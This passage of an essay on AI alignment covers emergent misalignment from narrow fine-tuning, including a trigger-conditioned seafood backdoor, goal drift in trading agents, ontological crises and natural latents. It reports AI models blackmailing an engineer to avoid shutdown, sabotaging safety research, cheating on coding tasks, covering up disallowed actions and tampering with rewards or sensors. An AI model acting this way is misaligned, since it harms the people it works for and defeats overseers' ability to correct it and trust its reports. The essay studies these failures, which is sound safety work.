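Another reason is that, after training, an agent that falls into a pit because of a false belief will revise the belief if it can learn, whereas an agent that achieves the wrong goal observes nothing wrong. Yudkowsky used this asymmetry in *AGI Ruin* (2022) to argue that the abilities of very capable systems will carry over to new situations better than their alignment. The argument depends on nobody supplying feedback about the goal, but in the care home, a nurse who visits the wrong residents does supply it. The argument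 is also weaker if the learner starts with a lot of information about what people want, as language models do and CoinRun's agent did not.

### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

That background knowledge has also caused failures. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security holes and doesn't mention them. The resulting model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples said they wanted insecure code for a class. The code in those examples was just as insecure, so the model must have generalized from something it inferred about the assistant who wrote it.

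Owain Evans, whose team did this work, explained the leading hypothesis in an interview with Qureshi (2026). The examples fit both an assistant that is malicious in general and one that is helpful and honest about everything except Python code. The second kind hardly ever appears in the text that models learn from, so the first is more probable. Evans stressed that this isn't a full explanation, since neural networks can learn narrow habits.

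Later experiments by the same team used training examples that contained no bad behavior. The team collected 90 biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his favorite composer and soup. Each fact is also true of many other people, so a filter that checked the examples one at a time would have found nothing to remove. A model fine-tuned on answers that matched these facts gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the examples contained no politics.

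Another experiment is more similar to the hip ward example. The fine-tuning data consisted of recipes, mostly normal, but those with fish or seafood included a harmful ingredient. When asked how to make money quickly, the model gave sensible advice, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. The model would have passed a safety test that had no questions about the sea, yet a user planning a fishing trip would have triggered the failure unintentionally.

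Evans's team built these datasets to produce the effect, but ordinary training can also produce it. Evans described work at Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks in a realistic training setup and became misaligned more broadly. When researchers then used it as a coding assistant on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

### Which lessons carry over

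If a narrow bad lesson can spread this widely, a good one might too, and developers have started to measure when it does. The most detailed results are in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In 2025 Anthropic found that models from across the industry, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

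Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude's behavior mainly to a gap in its training. Nearly all the safety examples were conversations, whereas in the dilemmas the model was acting on its own with software tools. They hypothesize that where safety training leaves a gap, a model falls back on what it learned from text in general, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

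They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured its average rate of misbehavior across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| The AI resists a temptation much like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
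| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The surprising result is in the second row, where ten thousand demonstrations of the right action, in situations built to resemble the tests, removed only a third of the misbehavior. Adding reasons helped far more. The advice examples worked as well as the best test-like set with one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the user faces the dilemma in them and the AI takes no action. Their quality was crucial, since misbehavior was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for it.

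Underspecification plausibly explains these numbers. A model can fit the test-like demonstrations perfectly by learning only to "refuse this sort of bait", a rule that doesn't apply elsewhere. No rule that narrow fits a varied set of reasoned answers to other people's problems. Results from a broader automated audit support this explanation, since the model trained on advice did best and training on test-like cases hardly helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who trains on cases like those in a test can therefore no longer rely on that test to reveal misbehavior, most of which remains.

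Training on texts about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also helped. It cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the gains from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from a similar method. Documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to vanish after the model's reasoning training. On more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AIs. The two companies used different models, texts and tests, so the disagreement could have many causes, but it does mean that nobody should assume the method works everywhere.

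Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment, not an experimental result, but Lindsey's team has also been investigating real incidents, and Lindsey mentions AI systems that directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up disallowed actions. The judgment is consistent with Kutasov's results, in which the most obvious kind of training generalized badly and the better kinds took many attempts to find. After results on the blackmail tests had improved, Anthropic also looked for misbehavior in new simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript.

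### Goals over long runs

An agent can also encounter unfamiliar situations within a single task. As it works, its input fills up with news, messages and its own earlier actions, until the original instruction is a small part of what it reads. Goal drift is the tendency to depart from that instruction over time.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift by having four models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The instructions set one goal, such as maximizing profit, while emails and news items favored another, such as cutting emissions, without telling the models to switch. The drift score is the share of the available budget that, without this pressure, the agent puts into stocks that fit its assigned goal, minus the share it puts there under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. The models scored between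 0.51 and 0.93 with a plainly worded profit goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with an emissions goal. A more emphatic instruction reduced drift significantly in every case.

The experimenters wrote the messages to push the agent off course, so this isn't a pure case of ordinary change. But they drew the messages at random from a prepared set and didn't search for the most effective ones, so the setup is closer to a difficult workplace than to the attacks on KataGo.

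Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. GPT-4o-mini still drifted. The other models, which came from four developers and included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. The instructions were more explicit than in the earlier study, which probably helped, but GPT-4o-mini had the same instructions, so the newer models must be better at resisting drift.

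Then Menon and colleagues had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both been steady on their own, continued in the wrong direction. The versions that reason before acting resisted better, though only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal consistently. In a harder variant, which began with a long phase devoted to a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks but never sold the wrong ones, despite an explicit instruction to use the whole budget. Unlike CoinRun's agent, which was skilled but had the wrong goal, these agents could state the right goal while the record of past actions still influenced part of what they did.

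Resistance to drift was hard to predict from other traits. Qwen3-235B followed the instructions more reliably than Gemini 2.5 Flash or the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 when a later user message openly conflicted with them, but it did worse than both in several of the drift experiments. Results also differed between a simulated emergency room and the trading simulation.

However, drift need not keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) tracked how far models departed from a goal-consistent reference over many turns of conversation and found that the gap leveled off. This can happen if, for example, each turn keeps 80% of the existing gap and adds 0.05. The gap then settles at 0.05 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.25, where losses and additions balance. Halving the addition would halve that level. In the experiments, simple reminders of the goal lowered the level at which drift settled.

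### Does scale make the problem fade?

An optimist can object that most of these failures come from too little experience. A model trained on text about hip surgery can predict that healing patients walk very little, and broad enough pretraining (the initial training on general text) would leave few situations new. The drift results support this, since models from 2025 did not drift where their predecessors did. Repairs can also carry over to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark kept out of their development and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

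The evidence on emergent misalignment points the other way. Evans told Qureshi that its relation to model size is not well understood, but that bigger models don't seem to avoid it and can do more damage when it happens. (The written summary of the interview says stronger models are more vulnerable, but Evans did not claim that.) The Hitler experiment shows why knowledge might not protect a model from emergent misalignment. Only a model that knows a lot about Hitler can recognize him from his taste in soup and music. Evans's team got a similar effect with US presidents, some far less prominent in the training text, and a model that has read more could presumably recognize even more obscure figures.

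Pretraining therefore reduces one source of distributional brittleness by supplying the facts needed to read a new situation correctly, which V lacked in the surgical ward. Another source remains, because pretraining doesn't determine which of the many characters and goals compatible with the later training a model will adopt. Where the later training has gaps, pretraining fills them with whatever was common in the text. The improvement in Claude's behavior since Opus 4.5 isn't good evidence for the optimist either, because Anthropic changed the safety training at the same time. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale.

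Scale also raises the standard that a model has to meet. Evans points out that if a billion people use a chatbot every month, a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously misaligned behavior would affect a great many of them. If each person runs that risk once, that is about a million people. More capable models also get new kinds of work. Safety training based on conversations was good enough for Claude while people mostly talked to it, but not after Claude began to act on its own with tools, a change that came about because the models had improved.

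## Revising the world model: ontological brittleness

In the hip ward, V was applied to a new kind of resident, but their records had the same fields as before. In the dementia example, a new world model changes the fields, and V is not defined on the new ones.

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes this failure in general form. An agent's goal is a utility function U, which gives a number to every state in O₀, the set of states in its ontology. If the agent comes to believe that a new set of states, O₁, describes the world better, U gives no value to the states the agent now reasons about, so it can't compare plans until U is translated into a function on O₁. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

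His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the programmer can write the goal in terms of atoms. Then the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the basic description. Physicists have a quantum account of temperature, but they had to work it out, and the old utility function doesn't contain it.

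### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc proposes a translation method for a simple class of world models. Each model has a finite list of hidden states. When the agent takes an action x, the model moves to a new state with probabilities given by a table Tˣ, and the agent then receives a sensor reading with probabilities given by a table A. Both models use the same actions and readings, because these depend on the agent's body and not on its theory of the world. The method goes as follows:

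1. Look for a map φ that takes each new state to the old ones. The map is stochastic, meaning that it gives a probability for each old state, so a new state can count as half one old state and half another.
2. Look for a second map ψ in the opposite direction. (De Blanc writes it φ⁻¹, though it need not be an exact inverse.)
3. Check whether the old model can simulate the new one. Translate a new state into old terms with φ, predict the effect of an action with the old table, and translate the result back with ψ. This should match the new model's own prediction. The sensor readings should match too.
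4. Check in the same way whether the new model can simulate the old one.
5. Adjust φ and ψ until the total mismatch is as small as possible.
6. Give each new state the average utility of the old states to which φ sends it.

The total mismatch is

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero when the two agree and infinite when the approximation rules out something that the original allows.

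The method uses only the structure of the two models and ignores the names of their states. If the models were identical apart from those names, the best φ would match each state to its counterpart.

### A corridor with five places instead of four

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, but stepping toward the wall at either end leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four places are worth 0, 0, 0 and 1. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

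A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found several different solutions. The best one gave this map:

| New place | Old place, according to φ | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. The sensor readings are enough to explain this result, because in the old model only place 4 produces the reading "right end". If φ sends the new right end to old place 4 with probability r, the mismatch in readings there is −log r, which is zero only when r is 1. But because the readings are enough, the corridor is an easy case. An agent whose goal was to see the right-hand wall would have ended up in the same place without translating anything.

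The translation works less well for other goals. Suppose the old places had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, so that each step to the right added the same amount. The new places then come out at 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The right end is still best, but the two middle steps add half as much as the outer ones, although nothing in the new corridor corresponds to this difference. The old model has no state for the middle place, and translating that place into old terms and back gives the same place only 28% of the time.

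De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and meant to open the subject. It covers only models with finitely many states, and the computation becomes infeasible when a model has many states. He leaves open what to do about continuous models, time steps of different sizes, and replaced sensors or motors. He also questions the sharp line between being unsure which model is right and being unsure which state the world is in. One could instead use a single large model, give utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalize to the rest. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

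### When one concept becomes several

"The right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same place in the old corridor but are different places in the new one, so an agent told to stand there now has two possible places to go. De Blanc mentions the second reading only as a far-fetched one. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, developed a more general account of such splits, which he called model splintering.

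Armstrong describes a model by the features it uses, the environments it covers and the probabilities it assigns. A refinement is a new model that covers at least the same environments and does better by some standard, such as accuracy. One old environment can correspond to several new ones. For example, the ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume, temperature and amount, and treats all gases alike. The van der Waals equation also accounts for the space the molecules occupy, which differs between gases. The old environment "a liter of gas at standard temperature and pressure" therefore splinters into several new ones, such as a liter of nitrogen and a liter of oxygen.

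Such a split does not always damage a goal. An engineer who wants to keep a tank below a certain pressure can use either law, because both contain pressure. In Armstrong's definition, a scoring function splinters when its natural extensions to the new model disagree. An extension must match the old scores wherever the old model applied. Without the word "natural", every concept would splinter, because anyone can invent an extension that makes an arbitrary exception for one object. Armstrong takes "natural" to mean roughly "simple", so the definition is only as exact as the measure of simplicity it uses.

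The concept of honor is an example of a damaging split. It has covered reputation, personal integrity, noble rank, chastity and the readiness to take revenge. In societies where these usually went together, people experienced honor as one definite thing. Armstrong asks how badly things would have gone if Homer had programmed an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honor. Today that AI could raise a man's reputation by hiding his frauds, and the old concept would not determine whether this increased his honor.

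Even a concept from chemistry can require such a decision. *Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, considers an agent that values diamond and then learns about neutrons. The agent must now decide whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts, since carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier. The article compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees once we know that minds are made of parts and that chimpanzees share some of ours. Learning more about neutrons or brains won't answer either question, because each is partly about what to value.

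### Comfort, pain signals and a sedative

Suppose the care home's old world model had one variable for a resident's comfort, which V used in its score. A new model replaces it with two variables, p for the strength of the pain signals in her nerves and d for her distress, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In all 5,000 labeled records, p and d happened to be equal, so the nurses' judgments fit a definition of comfort as 1 − p, as 1 − d, or as the average of the two.

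The AI is now choosing a treatment for a woman with a sore hip. A painkiller would reduce her pain signals and her distress equally. A sedative would remove most of her distress, but she would lie on the hip all night, which would make the pain signals slightly stronger.

| Option | p | d | 1 − p | 1 − d | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Painkiller | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
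| Sedative | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

The three definitions agree about the first two options, where p and d are still equal, but they rank the sedative last, first and second respectively. They aren't the only definitions that fit the old records. If pain signals get weight w and distress gets 1 − w, every w fits those records perfectly. The sedative then scores 0.9 − 0.5w, so it beats the painkiller when w is below 0.4 and is worse than no treatment when w is above 0.8.

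This resembles the earlier case in which walking, appetite and freedom from pain always agreed in training, so one could fairly ask whether it is just another distribution shift. One difference is that the old records listed those three cues separately, so a nurse could have labeled an invented case in which they conflicted. But nobody could have described the sedated woman using only the variable "comfort".

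De Blanc's method might well make the wrong choice here. A sedated woman doesn't grimace or press the call button, and in the old model the absence of both indicates comfort. The sensor terms would therefore push φ toward translating "sedated, with strong pain signals" as "comfortable". The predictions about what happens next might push the other way, for instance if she wakes up worse, but the method has no term for whether anyone would endorse the result.

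The home could ask the nurses. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't spelled out, which more feedback can supply, from preferences that are undefined. *Reward splintering for AI design* gives an easy case, in which an AI finds that smiles and inner happiness don't always occur together, and answers that we clearly value the inner state. By analogy, distress should count for more than nerve signals, which favors the sedative. That may be right for one bad night, but by the same reasoning a woman sedated all week would count as comfortable, and some nurses would object. Work on concept extrapolation aims to make such choices systematic.

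### Can an agent abandon its own ontology?

In 2011, Armstrong published an informal typology that ranked ontological crises by danger. An agent that can no longer understand the world can do little harm. If an agent's goal is scrambled into something alien, people may notice. Armstrong thought the most dangerous case was a new goal that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because the change would be hard to detect.

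A commenter objected that an agent of the kind these discussions assume would never have such a crisis. The agent's designers state its prior, meaning its initial probabilities for different hypotheses, in the same ontology as its utility function. Such an agent learns by Bayes' rule,

P(h | data) ∝ P(data | h) · P(h),

which can only move belief among hypotheses that already have some probability. A hypothesis in a different ontology starts at zero and stays there. The agent will either grow more and more confused or, if its hypotheses are rich enough, model the new facts in the old terms. Its utility function applies throughout, though it may no longer refer to what the designers had in mind.

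In an example from Arbital, an agent wants as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. The agent can consider only universes made of classical atoms. Its webcam then shows the results of quantum experiments. The simplest explanation available to it is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. So the agent tries to make diamond in the imagined universe outside that computer. We can't predict what it would do in our universe, but it has no reason to make diamonds here.

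The objection seems correct about agents of this kind. De Blanc even suggests something similar, since he expects the programmer in practice to specify many ontologies and translate the utility function into all of them before switching the agent on. But the agent in Arbital's example is arguably worse off than one in an open crisis, because a planner that gets no value will probably stop or report an error, while one that gets a number for the wrong thing will carry on.

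The care home could easily end up in the second situation. After the upgrade, V needs a comfort value, so an engineer writes a line of code to compute it as 1 − d. The software runs again and every old test gives the same result, but the engineer has decided, perhaps without realizing it, how to treat sedated residents.

Another reply is that the problem comes from writing goals by hand. Commenters on Arbital's page argued that everyone already considers it a dead end to specify a model of the world and point to the diamond in it. A system that learned what a "programmer" is from its perceptions could relearn it the same way under new physics. This is a good reply for V, which the nurses can retrain by labeling records in the new format, though each revision requires new labels and someone has to notice that the revision matters. Arbital also points out that if an agent has to find the people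 to consult in its own world model, the concept of a programmer may need translating too.

### Which real systems can have their ontology replaced?

In most neural networks, the number of units stays fixed and learning changes only the connection weights, so one could say that learning changes a network's parameters but not its ontology. Changing the weights can still change the representation that a value concept V takes as input. If engineers train the world model and V together, the two can adapt to each other. If they train V on one version of the world model and then update only the model, V may evaluate the new representation incorrectly.

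*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a minimal example. An agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 and 10% confident that it is in state 2, and its world model encodes this belief as (0.9, 0.1). The reward function reads this encoding directly. After further training, the model might encode the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward equals the first number, it drops from 0.9 to 0.1 even though neither the world nor the agent's belief has changed. The agent now has reason to do the opposite of what it did before. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent updates to its world model. The paper also describes a design without that incentive, in which the agent plans as if it will keep using its current model.

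This is only a relabeling, which de Blanc's method would in principle repair by swapping the two numbers. Real training also changes what a network represents. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared a language model's internal features at several points in its pretraining. Early features tended to detect particular tokens (words or pieces of words), while later ones detected abstract grammatical categories, and some low-level features faded away. The changes continued after accuracy leveled off, so a steady test score doesn't show that the internal features have stayed the same. These features concern grammar, however, and the study doesn't show that concepts such as comfort change in the same way.

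A language model's representations can also change while it reads a prompt. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) showed Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk between neighboring words on a grid. The model's internal representations of the words came to reflect their positions on the grid, which had nothing to do with their usual meanings. But *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that openly available models had trouble using such new meanings in simple tasks, even when their internal states encoded them, and that the best closed models of the time were also unreliable. A model might therefore represent a new distinction between pain and distress while still acting on the old concept of comfort.

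The clearest candidates are AI agents that work from an explicit ontology, such as a company's written definitions of "customer" and "revenue". *AgentOnto* (2026) tested one that edits its ontology after users correct it. The test covered 22 corrections and included 29 requests to check that previously correct behavior survived. Of the methods compared, only AgentOnto consistently updated the ontology correctly, fixed the problem, applied the fix to related requests and preserved earlier behavior. A comparison system that never changed its ontology reproduced only 22 of the 29 results it had previously got right, because the language model doing the analysis gave different answers on different runs. So if an agent's judgments change after an update, engineers can't assume that the new ontology is responsible.

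*Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes a further step for agents that meet something their ontology doesn't cover. The system would suggest a new concept, and a human expert would approve it before it entered the ontology. The expert could also use this review to ask how the new concept affects existing goals. But an expert who checks only that "pain signals" and "distress" are accurate concepts would approve both without deciding what should happen to the goal of comfort.

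Replacing the whole of physics is therefore a poor guide to where ontological brittleness will first appear. Arbital makes the related point that an agent that wants diamonds would probably find a more efficient way to represent them long before it discovered new physics. Engineers already routinely update models and rewrite databases. In business software, the damage from such a change is likely to be a wrong report. I know of no published case of a deployed system whose values failed in this way.

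### Defining goals over percepts

The set of possible sensor readings is a part of an agent's ontology that doesn't change when its theory of the world does, so a goal defined over those readings, or percepts, would survive any revision. De Blanc cites AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, which tries to maximize the numbers arriving on a reward channel. He rejects this approach because we care about what the agent does to the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may manipulate the signal.

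Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reviews an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about how strong the temptation would be. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it can earn honestly, where the maximum is 1. Choosing the box is worth at least P. Declining it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). The agent will therefore choose the box whenever

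P > 1/(2 − r).

If honest work earns 0.8, the agent needs to be about 83% sure that the box exists, and it can become more certain by exploring. In the care home, an AI that values a pain monitor's readings could do very well by disconnecting the monitor.

Careful training may not remove the ambiguity about what an agent's goal is. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that an agent rewarded for a good state of the world may conclude that its goal is the reward signal itself, and that no observation can refute this conclusion.

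Hibbard proposes that the agent should first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model. The agent would then gain nothing by fooling its own sensors with a delusion box, provided that its model includes the deception. But the designer has to describe what the agent should value before the agent has learned its model, which creates the risk of an ontological crisis. As Hibbard acknowledges, the description may match nothing in the model, and then the agent fails or keeps searching. He expects the approach to work for agents in the physical world, where designers know roughly what kinds of objects exist.

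*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* develops an intermediate option. The reward depends on what the agent would observe if it carried out a certain experiment, even if it never does. For example, an agent might make paperclips inside a closed box. Opening the shutter lets the agent see the paperclips but ruins them, so the agent has to keep the shutter closed most of the time and still care about what is inside. Because the reward is defined using only actions and observations, it has a value in every ontology. However, it cannot distinguish between states that no experiment could tell apart. The essay also leaves open how to derive such a reward from a goal stated in one particular ontology.

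For the woman with the sore hip, the experiment might be to let the sedative wear off and ask her how the night was, or to measure the activity in her nerves while she sleeps. Either test would keep its meaning however often the world model was upgraded, but the two could give different results on whether the sedative made her comfortable, and someone would still have to choose which one defines comfort.

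## When a value can carry over to a new world model

The concept of comfort splits once a model separates pain signals from distress, but other concepts survive much larger revisions. People measured temperature before anyone knew that it depends on the motion of atoms, and a fever of 39 degrees still means the same thing. Before upgrading an AI's world model, an engineer would want to know which of the AI's values rely on concepts that will carry over, as temperature did, rather than split like comfort.

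### What a person's values refer to

A world model contains observables, such as the light reaching a camera, and latent variables inferred from them, such as trees, molecules and other people's feelings. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about latent variables. For example, a daughter wants her mother in a care home to be comfortable, not just to look comfortable on a video call, and she wants this even if she will never learn the truth.

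A person's wish is about the real world, but its terms come from her model of the world, which may be wrong. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, no fact about the world makes the wish come true or fail. The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in her model, and to define "correspond".

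Asking people doesn't avoid the problem. If an AI asks them to rank possible worlds from pictures, they will rank worlds with pictures of mass graves low, and the AI may learn that they prefer hidden genocides. If it asks them to rank its actions instead, they have to predict the consequences, and some actions may not fit into their world model at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a premodern one.

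Inferring values from behavior has a similar weakness. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, show formally that an AI doing this can go systematically wrong if it ignores the concepts behind the behavior. For example, if a nurse doesn't distinguish sedation from sleep, an AI that does may conclude that the nurse values sedation. They propose inferring a person's concepts and values together, and their experiments suggest that people do this when they interpret one another.

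An AI could adopt the person's model and inherit its bad predictions, or keep its own better model, in which the person's concepts may be undefined. In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Wentworth pointed out that the world consisted of quantum fields long before any human model contained them, so quantum fields can't be the inputs to human values. The actual inputs aren't guaranteed to correspond to anything in the world, but some seem to. For example, even an alien with a very different model could notice that trees form a recurring pattern and that examining one tree tells you about others.

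### Two conditions that guarantee a translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this observation about trees into a theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turn out to be. The theorem uses two conditions. Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything the two parts have in common:

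P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Once you know Λ, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. You can work out the temperature from either of two well-separated chunks of the gas, provided each has a vast number of molecules. Once you know it, the motions of the molecules in one chunk don't help you predict those in the other. A variable can also meet just one of the conditions. "Warmer than 20 degrees" is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because measuring one chunk would still give you information about the exact temperature of the other. A complete list of the molecules in one chunk mediates, but you couldn't reconstruct it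 from the other chunk.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable that mediates determines every variable that is redundant. For the gas, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose Bob has an unfamiliar theory of heat, with a latent variable M that mediates between the chunks.
2. Fix M at some value. The chunks are now independent, so a temperature calculated from one is independent of a temperature calculated from the other.
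3. The two calculated temperatures always agree, because temperature is redundant.
4. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies. If the temperature could still be 20 or 21 degrees with equal probability, the two results would differ half the time.
5. So each value of M allows only one temperature, which means that temperature is a function of M.

The same reasoning shows that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ as his latent variable, since it trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's Λ has to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so Λ must be a function of X₂ as well, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can calculate the other's, so they have the same concept under different names.

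Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If each part determines Λ to within ε bits, any exact mediator determines it to within 2ε. In their example, a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times, notes the majority result, then does the same again. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority in one batch is almost always the majority in the other. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits and comes mostly from coins that are nearly fair. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

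De Blanc's method searches for the best available translation once both models exist. The engineer needs a test that works before the new model is built, and Wentworth and Lorell's conditions provide one. However, many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity always takes the same value in both observables and accounts for everything that links them.

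### What the theorem gives for comfort

Let X₁ be a resident's visible behavior and X₂ her nerve activity. In the 5,000 old records, distress and pain signals were always equal. The new model split comfort, even though comfort was an exact natural latent in those records, provided nothing else linked behavior to nerve activity. The home could have computed comfort from either one.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that both models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, the observables that make the concept natural. Alice and Bob may disagree about other observables. The new model predicts that a sedated woman can lie calmly while her nerves signal strongly, which the old model ruled out. The guarantee covers situations that the old model already predicted correctly, which excludes the sedated woman.

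Allowing for approximation helps only to a limited extent. Suppose pain and distress are each either high or low, equally often, and both models expect them to differ in one record out of a hundred. Knowing one then leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the other, so "little pain" and "little distress" are both approximate natural latents, and the theorem guarantees that each determines the other to within 0.16 bits. On average they are nearly the same concept. But they have opposite values in that one record, and a planner that discovers sedatives can make such records common. The guarantee is an average over the old mix of situations, so it can miss this failure, just as the low average error concealed V's failure on the sedation plan.

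Even with a perfect translation, the theorem covers only what an agent can compute, not what it pursues. If a new model of the body determines comfort, V's old input can be recovered, but somebody still has to connect the model to V. The translation may also be long and hard to find. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation contains all the information about their values, but nobody could use it as a goal without first locating those values among the molecules.

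It is also unclear whether "wellbeing" is a natural latent at all. In the same essay, Wentworth doubted that human values are natural in exactly the way that "tree" is, because trees are objects, while values are properties of certain objects (people). The doubt was mild, since Wentworth still gave about a 70% chance that many kinds of systems trained to predict would contain a simple representation of human values, though only about a 10% chance that current methods would produce an aligned AI by this route. Wentworth has since narrowed the claim to the things people value and is agnostic about the values themselves. On that view, pain, sleep and friendship might carry over to a new model even if the right way to combine them into "doing well" does not.

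*A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, criticizes work on natural latents for returning repeatedly to gases, dogs and biased coins and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness. One commenter on the essay groups "honesty" and "flourishing" with "pest", as words whose meaning includes a value judgment. Two farmers can make identical predictions about a fox and disagree about whether it is a pest. If "doing well" works the same way, even complete agreement about the residents would not guarantee agreement about the concept. A model that also covers the nurses could still represent "what these nurses would call doing well", because that is a fact about the nurses.

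Another commenter asks whether setting an ant trap is dishonest. The trap deceives the ants, which carry the poison home as food, but few people would call it a lie, perhaps because we don't regard ants as parties to a conversation. A much more capable AI could learn our concept of honesty correctly and still not apply it to us, for the same reason.

### Do separate networks form the same concepts?

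Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of minds to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how its observables are linked, and a system with limited capacity benefits from keeping only that. They point out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which they could not do unless they had already singled out the likely meanings. Similarities between neural networks would also be evidence. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when one learns from text and another from images. They suggested that the networks are approaching a shared model of reality.

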